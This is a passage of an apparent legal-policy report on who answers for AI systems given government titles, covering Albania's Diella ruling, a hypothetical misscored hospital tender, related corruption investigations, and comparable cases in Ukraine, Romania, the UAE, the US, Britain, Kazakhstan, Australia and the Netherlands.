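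The judges also seem to have taken a view on the applicants' second complaint. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court held that creating the platform was within the prime minister's powers and that Diella performs no public functions. If so, the decrees gave Rama nothing he did not already have. This fits Article 102 but is hard to reconcile with the finding under letter c that the wording can have a legal effect on him, since it is unclear what that effect could be if he was already responsible. If the decrees did add to his responsibility, the applicants had a point, because the president may use only powers that the Constitution or a law has given him.

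### A title too weak to review

The court's decision not to strike down the provisions is defensible. The applicants feared that the government was quietly adding an AI system to the cabinet, and the court told them that Diella was not a member. An official who tries to use "Minister Diella" to avoid responsibility now faces a published ruling that Diella has no legal capacity and that AI cannot replace anyone's responsibility. Striking down the provisions would have added little to that, and might have implied that they had given Diella powers that needed to be removed.

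There is also a case for keeping abstract review narrow. If one-fifth of parliament could challenge any sentence in any appointment decree, every change of minister could end up before the Constitutional Court. The judges would spend much of their time on disputes that belong in parliament.

But the court's reasoning gives governments an incentive to grant titles with as little legal force as possible, because that makes the titles safer from this kind of review without reducing their political value. Rama presented Diella as a member of his cabinet and gave it the floor in parliament, and neither required a valid appointment. Another government could name a virtual minister of justice in the same way and expect the same ruling, as long as the decree made a person responsible for it.

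The applicants were also asking about the president's act rather than Diella's qualities. A decree is an official document, and a court can ask whether the president had the power to issue it without deciding what Diella is. In *Adams*, the British judges asked that sort of question about a detention order and overturned two convictions as a result. The Albanian majority never reached the question, because each ground it considered led back to what the decrees had failed to create.

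Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, argued that the court should have struck down the provisions as incompatible with the Constitution, Zëri reports. They must therefore have accepted that the court could review the provisions. Letter c is the most obvious basis for that review. If one reads the decrees as founding a ministry, they change the structure of government for everyone and look much more like a general rule.

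The majority has the stronger argument on jurisdiction, since the wording is addressed to one man. The dissenters' result would have been cleaner, because it would have removed the provisions that mention a ministry that does not exist. Instead, the decrees remain in force with their ministerial language intact, and a citizen who reads them without the judgment could easily believe that Albania has a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence.

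### Who could still bring a case

The ruling ends a challenge by opposition members to these two provisions. It does not protect what the government does with Diella next, and several later acts would be easier to challenge.

The clearest target for a challenge would be a general rule, such as a Council of Ministers decision requiring public bodies to follow Diella's assessment of bids. That decision would be normative because it would apply to every tender. The same 39 members could challenge it under letter c, and their first argument would be the court's statement that a tool cannot take over public powers. An organisation could also bring a case, as the journalists' groups did over TikTok, but it would have to show that the rule affected its own interests. An association of construction companies might be able to show this.

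If a future decree properly appointed Diella as a minister, in a separate entry, the court could examine the claim to a constitutional office under letter e. Diella would then fail the requirement to be eligible for parliament. The judgment therefore gives the government a strong reason to avoid such an entry.

Individuals can also complain under letter f that a public act has violated their constitutional rights, normally after trying the other courts. The court struck down even a presidential decree in one such case, that of Tirana's mayor, Erion Veliaj. The Council of Ministers dismissed him on 25 September 2025, ten days after the president appointed Rama's new cabinet. The procedure took five days, and nobody notified him or gave him the documents, according to the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Newsletter of the Constitutional Court Decisions November December 2025* (2026).

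The court annulled Veliaj's dismissal. It also annulled the president's decree setting a date to elect a new mayor, because that decree existed only to fill the vacancy, as Euronews Albania's *CC Returns Veliaj to Office, Declares Dismissal Unconstitutional* explains. The judges did not require Veliaj to go through the administrative courts first. Neither the election decree nor the sentence about Diella was a general rule, but Veliaj could point to a harm because he had lost his post. Rama is the person the Diella provisions affect individually, and he had asked for them.

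A company that lost a tender because of Diella would be closer to Veliaj's position, but it would usually have to try the ordinary remedies for bidders first. It would be challenging the award, and Diella's ministerial title would matter only if someone relied on it as a source of authority.

The 39 members could also demand a parliamentary committee of inquiry into how AKSHI built Diella and what the system does in procurement, because they make up more than a quarter of the chamber. If the majority refused, the 39 could bring a dispute under letter ç about a power of their own, and the objection that defeated them in October would no longer apply. The committee could request the code, contracts and records of human supervision, which the court did not need in order to decide Diella's legal status.

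Changing the rules would be harder. Under Article 150 of the Constitution, in the Constitute Project's English text, 50,000 voters can call for a referendum to repeal a law, but the provisions on Diella are in decrees, not laws. The same article lets them ask the president to hold a referendum on an issue of special importance, so opponents of AI ministers could try that. One-fifth of the members of parliament can also propose a constitutional amendment, such as one barring governments from giving ministerial titles to software. Passing it takes two-thirds of all members, or 94 votes. Even if all 57 members outside Rama's Socialist Party voted for it, they would need 37 Socialists to join them.

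## Who would answer for a wrong tender decision in Albania

A losing bidder's ordinary remedies come from Albania's public procurement law, no. 162 of 2020. The following case is hypothetical, because Diella is not known to have scored any real bids. It assumes that the government has given the software the larger role in tenders that Rama's announcement suggested.

### An invented tender

A state hospital wants a new heating system. Each bid can earn up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality, meaning the experience of the engineers who would do the work. The lowest bid gets all 60 price points. Every other bid gets 60 times the lowest price, divided by its own price. The hospital excludes any bid with fewer than 24 quality points.

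Three companies bid. Company A names three experienced engineers and scans their certificates into a single document. Diella registers only the first certificate and gives A 22 quality points instead of 32, which eliminates A. Company B then has the lowest price of the two remaining bids.

| Company | Price (million lek) | Correct quality score | Correct total | Diella's quality score | Diella's total |
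|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 92 | 32 | 92.0 | 22 | excluded |
| B | 100 | 30 | 85.2 | 30 | 90.0 |
| C | 108 | 34 | 85.1 | 34 | 89.6 |

B wins by 0.4 points, although A should have won by 6.8. The hospital will pay 8 million lek (about €87,000) more than it needed to.

### Who signs the award

The hospital is the contracting authority, the public body that runs the tender and signs the contract. Its director orders the purchase and appoints a committee to evaluate the bids. In this example the committee is made up of an engineer, an accountant and a lawyer from the hospital's staff, none of whom works for AKSHI. The committee ranks the bids and writes a report. The director, or an official acting for the director, then approves the result, and Rama does not sign any of the documents.

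In 2026 the government proposed a bill to amend the procurement law. The bill, *Për disa shtesa dhe ndryshime në ligjin nr.162/2020 “Për prokurimin publik”* (Kuvendi, the Albanian parliament, 2026), would define a procurement procedure as starting with the procurement order and ending with the signing of the contract, both of which are acts of the contracting authority. Its changes to the law's definitions and to the procurement agency's duties give Diella no task.

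The committee members are the first who owe A an explanation. Article 99 of the law provides for a summary report on the procedure. The EU directive that the law is meant to match requires such a report to name the rejected bidders and give the reasons for their rejection. "Fewer than 24 quality points" would be a poor reason, because it only restates the result. If the report gave a proper reason, such as "Company A offered one qualified engineer", A could immediately reply that it had offered three.

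If the committee members can say only that Diella produced the score, they have not explained the exclusion. They have also come close to letting a technological tool replace a public power, which the Constitutional Court ruled out in October 2026. The director is in a similar position, since approving the committee's report means taking responsibility for it.

The committee could check each exclusion by hand and leave the rest to the software, because exclusions are few and do the most harm. In this tender, that would have meant opening one document. The members might fairly reply that the hospital uses software because the files are too long to read, but that applies to a whole tender with 40 bids and thousands of pages, not to the few exclusions.

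The members would have a much better excuse if the government had ordered hospitals to accept Diella's scores. They would then have had no real choice, and whoever issued the order would have to justify it.

### The complaint

A's next step is to complain to the Public Procurement Commission. The Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open data on public contracts, describes the commission as the highest authority in Albania's procurement system. Companies file complaints electronically, and the commission publishes them in real time, along with its decisions. If several companies complained about misread certificates, journalists and other bidders could notice the pattern.

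A would have to act quickly. The EU's 1989 directive on procurement remedies requires at least ten days between an electronic notice of the award and the signing of the contract. It also bars the authority from signing while the first independent review body considers a complaint. Albania is not yet an EU member, but according to a footnote in the 2026 bill, the amended law would fully match this directive.

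The commission could decide A's case without understanding Diella, by counting the certificates in the file and comparing them with the tender conditions. The hospital would have to explain why it had counted one engineer. If it replied that the software had counted one, it would in effect be admitting that nobody had checked.

A less concrete score, such as one for how well a company had planned the work, would be harder to review because there would be no missing certificate to find. The commission could still annul the exclusion because the hospital couldn't explain it, but it might not be able to tell whether A deserved 22 points or 32. It would probably send the bids back to the committee. If the committee just ran Diella again, a language model could give the same file a different score, and nobody would know which score was right.

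Because the commission is not a court, the remedies directive also requires it to give written reasons for its decisions, which must be open to judicial review. If its members had used Diella to check A's file, A would in effect have appealed to the system that excluded it.

A separate body, the Public Procurement Agency, monitors how public authorities buy. The 2026 bill would make it publish the results and report to the European Commission every three years on recurring problems, fraud, corruption and conflicts of interest. This could expose a fault that affected many tenders, but it would not help A win this contract.

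### After the contract is signed

Suppose the commission rejects the complaint because it accepts the hospital's assurance that Diella checked every document. The hospital signs the contract with B, and A challenges the commission's decision in the Administrative Court of Appeal, where judges can examine whether the decision was lawful.

The hospital may now struggle to produce evidence for the score. Its staff have A's file and the score, but AKSHI has the instructions given to the model, the record of which version was running and any log of what the model read. If AKSHI kept no log, the hospital can defend the score only from the file, which supports A.

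A could win in court and still not get the work. *Relacion për projektligjin “Për disa shtesa dhe ndryshime në ligjin nr. 162”* (2026), the explanatory note to the bill, describes a recurring problem. The commission or the Administrative Court of Appeal sends a tender back to the evaluation stage after the authority has already signed the contract, and the legal effect of the ruling is unclear. Under the bill, the procedure ends when the contract is signed. The note presents this as a way to remove uncertainty, and by the time of a ruling B may have installed half the boilers. But a bidder who wins after signature could then probably get only money.

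This would make the period before the contract is signed very important. A company excluded by a human committee can often see the mistake from the committee's reasons. If A had to wait for AKSHI to find out what Diella had done, it could lose the contract in the meantime.

### Compensation from the state

Article 44 of the Constitution gives people a right to compensation, as the law provides, for damage from unlawful acts of state bodies. Law no. 8510 of 1999 governs the state administration's liability outside contracts. Because A would bring its claim against the public body, it would not have to prove which committee member had overlooked the certificates.

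The amount would depend on what the court counted as a loss. Suppose A spent 600,000 lek on preparing its bid and expected a profit of 5 per cent on the contract, or 4.6 million lek. A court that awarded only the bid costs would give A 600,000 lek. If the court awarded the lost profit instead, A would receive 4.6 million lek, and the public would be 12.6 million lek worse off, including the extra 8 million it is paying B.

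EU law would not excuse the hospital on the grounds that it had been reasonable to trust a government system. In *Strabag* (2010), a case about a contract in Graz, Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country cannot make compensation for a breach of procurement law depend on the authority being at fault. The ruling does not bind Albanian courts, but they would find it hard to ignore when applying a law that is supposed to match the directive completely.

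The hospital would pay any compensation from public money, so compensation alone would not penalise any official. The hospital could discipline the committee members for approving an exclusion without reading the file. Like the public servant in Loi and Spielkamp's example, they could answer that nobody had trained them to check Diella. That defence would be stronger if their managers had told them to trust the scores.

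A committee's carelessness would not be enough for a criminal case. Article 258 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence for someone with public duties to break the rules on equality in tenders in order to give others an unfair advantage. An official who noticed the missing certificates and kept quiet to help B might have committed this offence.

### Responsibility for the software

AKSHI would have to find out whether the language model missed two of the certificates or AKSHI's own script sent it only the first page. The script would be easier to fix, but AKSHI would have to explain the error in both cases, because its staff chose the system for this work, decided how to test it, and should have expected companies to submit scans.

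Diella's suppliers, Microsoft and OpenAI, are further removed from the hospital's decision, and A has no contract with either. AKSHI might have a claim against Microsoft, but cloud suppliers usually limit their liability. Microsoft could also argue that AKSHI should not have let a general language model exclude bidders without a check.

New EU product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Even if they applied in Albania, they would not cover a company's lost contract, because they compensate only individuals, for injury, damaged property or lost data.

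A rule in the 2026 bill could matter if one of Diella's suppliers wanted to bid. If a company had advised the contracting authority or helped prepare a tender, the authority would have to share the relevant information with the other bidders and give them enough time to bid. It could disqualify the company only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment, and only after giving it a chance to show that its involvement could not distort competition. But it is unclear whether building a scoring system for the whole government would count as preparing a particular tender.

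Rama's duty is political. The decree of September 2025 makes him responsible for Diella's "functioning", so members of parliament could ask him whether AKSHI had tested the system on scanned documents and how many other bids it had misread. The health minister would answer for the hospital. Each could refer questions to the other, Rama by saying that the hospital made the award and the health minister by saying that the hospital had used the prime minister's software. Dugdale could not do this over Crichel Down, because he held the offices on both sides of the sale.

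The decree does not make Rama the person who awarded the contract, and A could not use it to claim compensation from him personally.

### The investigation of AKSHI

Prosecutors are already investigating tenders at AKSHI. The Special Structure against Corruption and Organised Crime (SPAK), which handles cases against senior officials, suspects the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, of violating the equality of bidders as part of a structured criminal group. It is also investigating her deputy.

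The suspicion is that the criteria for several high-value tenders favoured certain companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Rama said Diella would make this kind of favouritism impossible.

After Karçanaj's lawyers appealed, the High Court replaced her house arrest with lighter measures. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported on 6 October 2026 that she must report to the judicial police on the first and third Tuesday of each month. She may not leave Albania, and the authorities have taken her passport.

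Six days later she went to the prosecutors' office with her lawyer and stayed for about three hours and 20 minutes. It was a Monday, which is not one of her regular reporting days. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* also reports that, in the wider case, the businessman Ergys Agasi was arrested in late August and prosecutors have been looking at his links with Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, who is under house arrest.

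These reports describe suspicions. Long before a trial, prosecutors can investigate a suspect, and a court can order house arrest or a travel ban to protect the investigation, not as punishment. A charge is the prosecutors' formal accusation, and a conviction requires a court to find the person guilty.

24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The article calls it a serious paradox that AKSHI, the agency behind an anti-corruption minister, was under investigation for rigging tenders. This is embarrassing for the government, but Gazeta Shqip's reports do not identify Diella's own contracts among the suspect tenders, and a case against AKSHI's former managers would not by itself show that anyone had manipulated the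 software.

It would give the losing bidder a reason to check whether the mistake was deliberate, though. Someone at AKSHI who knew that A always submitted scans could instruct Diella to ignore certificates after the first page. This would have the same effect as a tender condition that A could not meet, but the other bidders would never see the instruction. They can read a published condition and complain about it before the deadline. To find a hidden instruction, prosecutors would need AKSHI's code and a record of who had changed it.

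### The case of Belinda Balluku

Belinda Balluku was deputy prime minister and minister of infrastructure and energy in the cabinet that Rama presented alongside Diella. SPAK announced her indictment on 31 October 2025, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). Prosecutors alleged that she had manipulated procurement for the €190 million Llogara Tunnel. The same alleged offence is under investigation at AKSHI, but in Balluku's case prosecutors had brought a charge.

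On 19 November the Special Court of First Instance for Corruption and Organized Crime suspended her from office, and three days later it upheld the suspension. Rama challenged the suspension before the Constitutional Court. He argued that a minister has the immunity of a member of parliament and should therefore have the same procedural protection in a criminal case. He also said the suspension interfered with other bodies' powers over ministerial appointments.

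On 12 December the Constitutional Court put the suspension on hold while it considered the case. It held a public hearing on 22 January 2026 and rejected Rama's application on 6 February, which ended the hold. The court's published decision lists eight judges but not how they voted. They reportedly split four to four, which left the suspension in place without a majority view on how far a minister's immunity goes.

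Rama dismissed Balluku on 26 February as part of a wider reshuffle. European Western Balkans' *Indicted Deputy PM Belinda Balluku dismissed by Rama* (2026) reported that the accusations by then also covered the Tirana Outer Ring Road. The article attributes the November suspension to the Constitutional Court, but that court's decision shows that the special court had ordered it.

Prosecutors had also asked parliament to lift Balluku's immunity. Under Article 73 of the Constitution, they can investigate a member without parliament's permission but need it to make an arrest. Balluku had left the government by the time members were due to vote in early March, but she still had immunity as a member of parliament.

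The case also involves people who worked under Balluku. On 12 October 2026 Gentian Gjyli, a former head of the Albanian Road Authority, and Erald Elezi, a former director of the state electricity company KESH, were at the prosecutors' office, according to Top Channel's *Dosja Balluku, Erald Elezi dhe Gentian Gjyli dalin nga SPAK*. Their court hearing was postponed that day because of a lawyers' boycott.

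In a separate case in April 2026, prosecutors asked for a ten-year sentence for Evis Berberi, another former head of the road authority. They accused him of five counts of violating tender equality, six of taking bribes and one of money laundering. According to Vox News' *SPAK files a claim against the former head of ARRSH, Evis Berberi* (2026), a one-third reduction for a summary trial would cut the term to about six years and eight months. Only the court could convict and sentence him.

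Diella could not go through any of the steps in Balluku's case, and only some of them could fall on Rama instead.

| What happened to Balluku | Could it happen to Diella? | Who could face it instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors charged her | No, because it cannot commit an offence | Anyone who took part in the offence, including Rama if there were evidence against him |
| A court suspended her from office | No, because it holds no office, though a court could order AKSHI to stop using it | An official under investigation, or possibly Rama |
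| Prosecutors asked parliament to lift her immunity | No, because it has no immunity and nobody can arrest it | Rama, if prosecutors wanted to arrest him |
| The prime minister dismissed her | No, though Rama could have it renamed or switched off | AKSHI's director, or Rama himself through a vote of no confidence |

Rama would not become a criminal suspect merely because the decree puts Diella under his responsibility. Prosecutors would need evidence of what he had done and why. If Diella had simply misread A's certificates, the first three rows of the table would probably apply to nobody.

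Rama has also personally submitted a bill to limit the suspension of cabinet members by changing Article 242 of the Criminal Procedure Code, European Western Balkans reported. He has accused SPAK of overreach, while legal experts said the change would obstruct the 2016 justice reform. Balluku's case prompted the bill, but the new limits would presumably also cover Rama as head of the cabinet, so they could protect the one politician who answers for Diella.

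Officials can be dismissed without proof of a crime. Balluku lost her post before any court had convicted her, and parliament could remove Rama over a badly run AI system if a majority of all its members backed another prime minister. His party holds the majority, so Rama would be far more likely to blame AKSHI and replace its director. The director would then lose the job over Company A's exclusion without ever having seen the hospital's tender.

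## Other AI systems given public titles or put up for election

The Albanian decrees gave Diella no powers, but they named a person who answers for it. Other governments have presented AI systems as spokespeople, as advisers and, in Kazakhstan, as a voting member of a board. Two men have stood for election promising to follow instructions from software.

### Victoria Shi, a voice for Ukraine's foreign ministry

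Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi on 1 May 2024 as its AI spokesperson for consular affairs. The surname comes from the Ukrainian abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The avatar has the face and voice of Rosalie Nombre, a singer who agreed to take part, so the ministry avoided a dispute like the one over Anila Bisha's image.

Officials write and check the statements, and AI generates only the pictures and sound. The videos carry a QR code that links to the written text on the ministry's website, so viewers can tell a real statement from a fake.

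Ukraine's foreign ministry gave Shi its title in an announcement, and the avatar only reads text that people have written. If one of its videos told Ukrainians abroad to bring the wrong documents for a new passport, they could complain to the ministry. The ministry could find out who wrote the sentence, and the foreign minister would answer for it as he would for a printed leaflet. The ministry couldn't blame a language model, because no model chose the words. A journalist with a follow-up question would still need a human press officer.

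### Advisers to the Romanian and Emirati governments

Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented the AI system ION at a government meeting on 1 March 2023 as his "honorary adviser". ION would collect what Romanians wrote on social media and on its own website, and sort it into themes for the government. It had no vote, and Ciucă would have answered for anything he did with its summaries.

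The risk was in whose views reached the cabinet. People who post about politics are not a representative sample of voters, and a citizen whose message never got through would have no way to find out why. Ciucă left office that June, so Romania's parliament had little more than three months to question him as prime minister about his AI adviser.

On 20 June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would be "an advisory member" of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, the president had approved the change, and the system would support decisions and analyse them in real time. The plan followed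 trials with the cabinet, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*.

The system now seems to be in place. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of federal, ministerial and government company boards. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment on federal boards to January 2026. Neither source shows how far ministers rely on it.

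Appointing an adviser without a vote does not change who is legally responsible for decisions. Under the UAE's constitution, the prime minister and ministers answer collectively to the president and to the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. They answered to the same small group before the AI system became an adviser.

A greater concern is that the same system was due to advise federal bodies, the Ministerial Development Council (since renamed the AI and Development Council) and the cabinet. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*, the council reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet. If the system underestimated the cost of a new hospital, the health authority's board, the council and the cabinet could each approve the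 figure, believing that the other two had checked it. Ministers could reduce this risk by having one of the three work without the system, or by asking human analysts to repeat the calculation.

### Two candidates who promised to obey software

Victor Miller, who worked at a public library in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor in 2024 on behalf of VIC, the "Virtual Integrated Citizen". VIC was a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Miller said VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out.

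Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected. State law requires a candidate to be a "qualified elector", a person entitled to vote, and Gray argued that only a real person could be one. He also complained that Miller had filed as "VIC" instead of his full name. Local officials treated Miller as the candidate, since he was eligible himself, and listed him on the ballot as Victor Miller. In the August primary he received 327 votes, about 3 per cent, and was eliminated.

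During the campaign, OpenAI cut off VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to find another way to run VIC. If this had happened after he took office, a San Francisco company that Cheyenne's residents could not vote out would have switched off the city's supposed decision-maker.

In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 as "AI Steve", under rules that let candidates use a name they commonly go by. Endacott himself would have taken the seat if he had won. Officials had a valid nomination from a human being, so they had no reason to decide whether software can be a member of Parliament.

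Voters could talk to an AI version of Endacott on his website. The software would turn their conversations into proposals for local volunteers to score. Endacott promised to vote in the House of Commons for the proposals that a majority supported, even when he disagreed. He received 179 votes, and the Green Party won the seat.

Neither promise would have bound the winner. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so no judge could have ordered Endacott to vote as AI Steve's users wished. The Commons also resolved in 1947 that its members should not make contracts with outside bodies that limit their freedom to act in Parliament. A promise to voters isn't a contract of that kind, so Endacott was free to make the promise and to break it. Voters can force a by-election through a recall petition, but only after certain events, such as a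 prison sentence or a long suspension from the Commons, and these don't include breaking a promise about how to vote.

Miller's promise would have failed for the simpler reason that the law gives a mayor's powers to the mayor, and a campaign promise cannot transfer them to a chatbot. If Miller had vetoed a local law at VIC's direction, the veto would still have been his. Anyone challenging it in court would have had to name him or the city as the defendant, and a prosecutor who suspected bribery would have examined what Miller had done, including any changes he had made to the instructions given to VIC.

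The promises would still have affected how well decisions were explained to voters. A resident who asked why parking charges had gone up would learn no more from "VIC decided" than an excluded bidder would from an unexplained Diella score. Endacott could at least have said how many volunteers had supported a proposal. But he also chaired Neural Voice, the company behind the avatar, so he had some control over the software he promised to follow. A voter who distrusted the results would have had to ask his own company how it had produced them.

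### SKAI's seat on the board of Kazakhstan's state fund

SKAI is the only one of these systems whose owner says it has a vote. The name stands for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, after the state holding company that controls many of Kazakhstan's largest oil, uranium, railway and electricity businesses. Samruk-Kazyna has assets of $96 billion, according to Smolina (2026) in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, and the prime minister chairs its board.

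Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. It analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called the change a "quantum leap" in which people and technology would make decisions together. Unlike the Albanian decrees, the announcement did not name anyone who would answer for the system.

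The government, as the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the annual report for 2025, dates the election to 26 September and records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after that. Samruk-Kazyna (2025) announced that the government had elected a human member, Yerbolat Dossayev, by decree in December. He missed all three board meetings held between his election and the end of the year.

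The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* also described SKAI as an independent voting member when it first took part. The fund's annual reporting is more cautious. The annual report profiles the human directors but not SKAI, and says the board used AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations, which is an adviser's work. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page of the sustainability report, counts SKAI among the board's eight members but lists only four independent directors, all human.

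SKAI has kept its place on the board, however. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice from May, stated that the board "consists of eight people", a total that includes SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's online list of members, *Board of Directors*, still listed SKAI in August.

#### Does SKAI's vote count in law?

An AI system probably cannot legally be a director of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. Article 54 of the country's law *On joint stock companies* allows only an individual to be a director, and directors may not pass their functions to anyone else. The fund has its own statute, *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012), but general company law applies unless that statute provides otherwise.

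When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited Article 8 of its statute, under which the board consists of a chairman and members whom the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a commentary for the law firm Unicase, argues that Article 8 determines who elects the directors but doesn't change who is eligible. He is right, because on the fund's reading the government could also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow.

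Kazakhstan's Parliament amended Article 8 in January 2026 but did not settle the matter. The new sentence, which took effect six months after publication, requires the board to use an AI system in its activities but does not make the system a member or give it a vote. "Use" is the ordinary word for a tool, though a lawyer for the fund could argue that Parliament was approving SKAI's role. Another law bars AI from joining the board.

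The amendment also requires a "local" system. Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such a system must run on its owner's or operator's infrastructure, without a connection to public networks. The same law sorts AI systems by autonomy. A low-autonomy system makes recommendations and a person always makes the final choice, while a medium-autonomy system makes decisions that people can correct or cancel. SKAI is a low-autonomy system if it only prepares recommendations, but not if the board actually counts its vote, because a person would then no longer make every part of the final choice.

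#### When one vote would matter

At the end of 2025 the board had seven human members and SKAI. Company law gives each director one vote, and a decision needs a simple majority of those attending. If all seven humans agree, SKAI's vote does not affect the outcome.

Suppose instead that they split four to three in favour of buying a mining company, and SKAI votes against. The vote is then tied at four to four, and the purchase fails unless the fund's charter gives the chairman a casting vote and he supports it. Without SKAI's vote, the purchase would go through. SKAI's vote can also help pass a proposal that the humans alone would have rejected by four to three. This happens if the chairman and two others are in favour, SKAI joins them to tie the vote, and the charter allows the chairman a casting vote.

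SKAI could also affect whether a meeting is valid. At least half the members must take part, which means four on a board of seven. If three humans and SKAI attend, there are enough members only if SKAI counts as one.

Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were absentee meetings, in which directors send in ballots. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot, and whether signing it would amount to the delegation that the law forbids. The minutes of in-person meetings must show how each director voted, so the fund should at least have a record of what SKAI did at those meetings and whether anyone counted its vote.

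Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI. This is sensible for a large transaction, but the risk seems small. Under Article 58 of the company law, a shareholder can challenge a board decision in court if it harms the rights or interests of the shareholder or the company, and a director can challenge it if they voted against it or did not take part. The fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. An investor who owns shares in one of the fund's companies is not a shareholder of the fund, so in practice the challenge would probably have to come from a director.

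#### Who would pay for a bad decision?

Directors in Kazakhstan must act conscientiously and exercise "objective independent judgment". The company can sue them for losses they cause, in the cases the law sets out. A director is not liable if they voted against the decision, or if they show that they acted properly, on up-to-date information, and reasonably believed the decision would benefit the company.

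Suppose SKAI's analysis overstated the mining company's reserves, five directors relied on it, and the fund lost $200 million. The fund could not sue SKAI, just as Bisha could not sue Diella. The directors could say that they had used the best information available and, since 2026, that the law required them to use AI. That defence would be weak if an experienced director should have noticed the error, but stronger if the error lay deep in the geological data. The AI law makes those who create and operate a system responsible according to their roles, so the team that runs SKAI might also have to answer for the loss.

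A lawsuit by the fund would normally depend on its shareholder, the government. The prime minister leads the government and also chairs the fund's board, so he would have an obvious interest in not suing over a decision he had supported. This conflict existed before SKAI joined, and giving software a vote does not remove it.

On 11 November 2026 the authorities detained Zhakupov and the head of the national railway company on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, Smolina reports. Nothing connects the suspicion with SKAI. Zhakupov lost his post as the fund's chief executive 14 months after he had welcomed SKAI to the board, and Zhenis Kassymbek took over on 1 December. The same day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency". Its managers' performance is now due to be assessed by 31 March 2027.

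The table runs from pure symbol to formal vote.

| System | Title and its source | Power | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Shi | Spokesperson, by ministry announcement | Reads statements that officials write | Ukraine's foreign minister |
| ION | Honorary adviser, presented by the prime minister | Summarises public opinion | Romania's prime minister |
| UAE National AI System | Advisory member, announced by the prime minister with the president's approval | Advises the cabinet and federal boards | Ministers and board members |
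| AI Steve | Name under which Steve Endacott stood | None, but he promised to follow the results of its consultations | Endacott, if elected |
| VIC | Campaign name only, with Victor Miller on the ballot | None, but he promised to carry out its decisions | Miller, if elected |
| SKAI | Board member, elected by the government as shareholder | A vote, according to the fund, though probably invalid | The human directors and the government |

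## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands: who answered

Two automated systems without a government title have affected far more people than Diella or SKAI. In Australia, the Robodebt program told about 433,000 people, without a proper legal basis, that they owed the government money. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model during years when it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. Nobody disputed that the human ministers in charge of these systems had to answer to parliament.

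### How Robodebt invented debts

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. People report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the benefits agency. The tax office also has earnings figures, but they cover longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

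Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. The tax office has a total of A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings each time they reported zero.

The table uses a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

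| While on benefits | What really happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, and people who move in and out of work are the least likely to have it.

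In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court's judgment on a class action by people with Robodebts, Murphy (2021) describes what happened next. The system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, it treated the averaged income as real and demanded repayment. People often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors.

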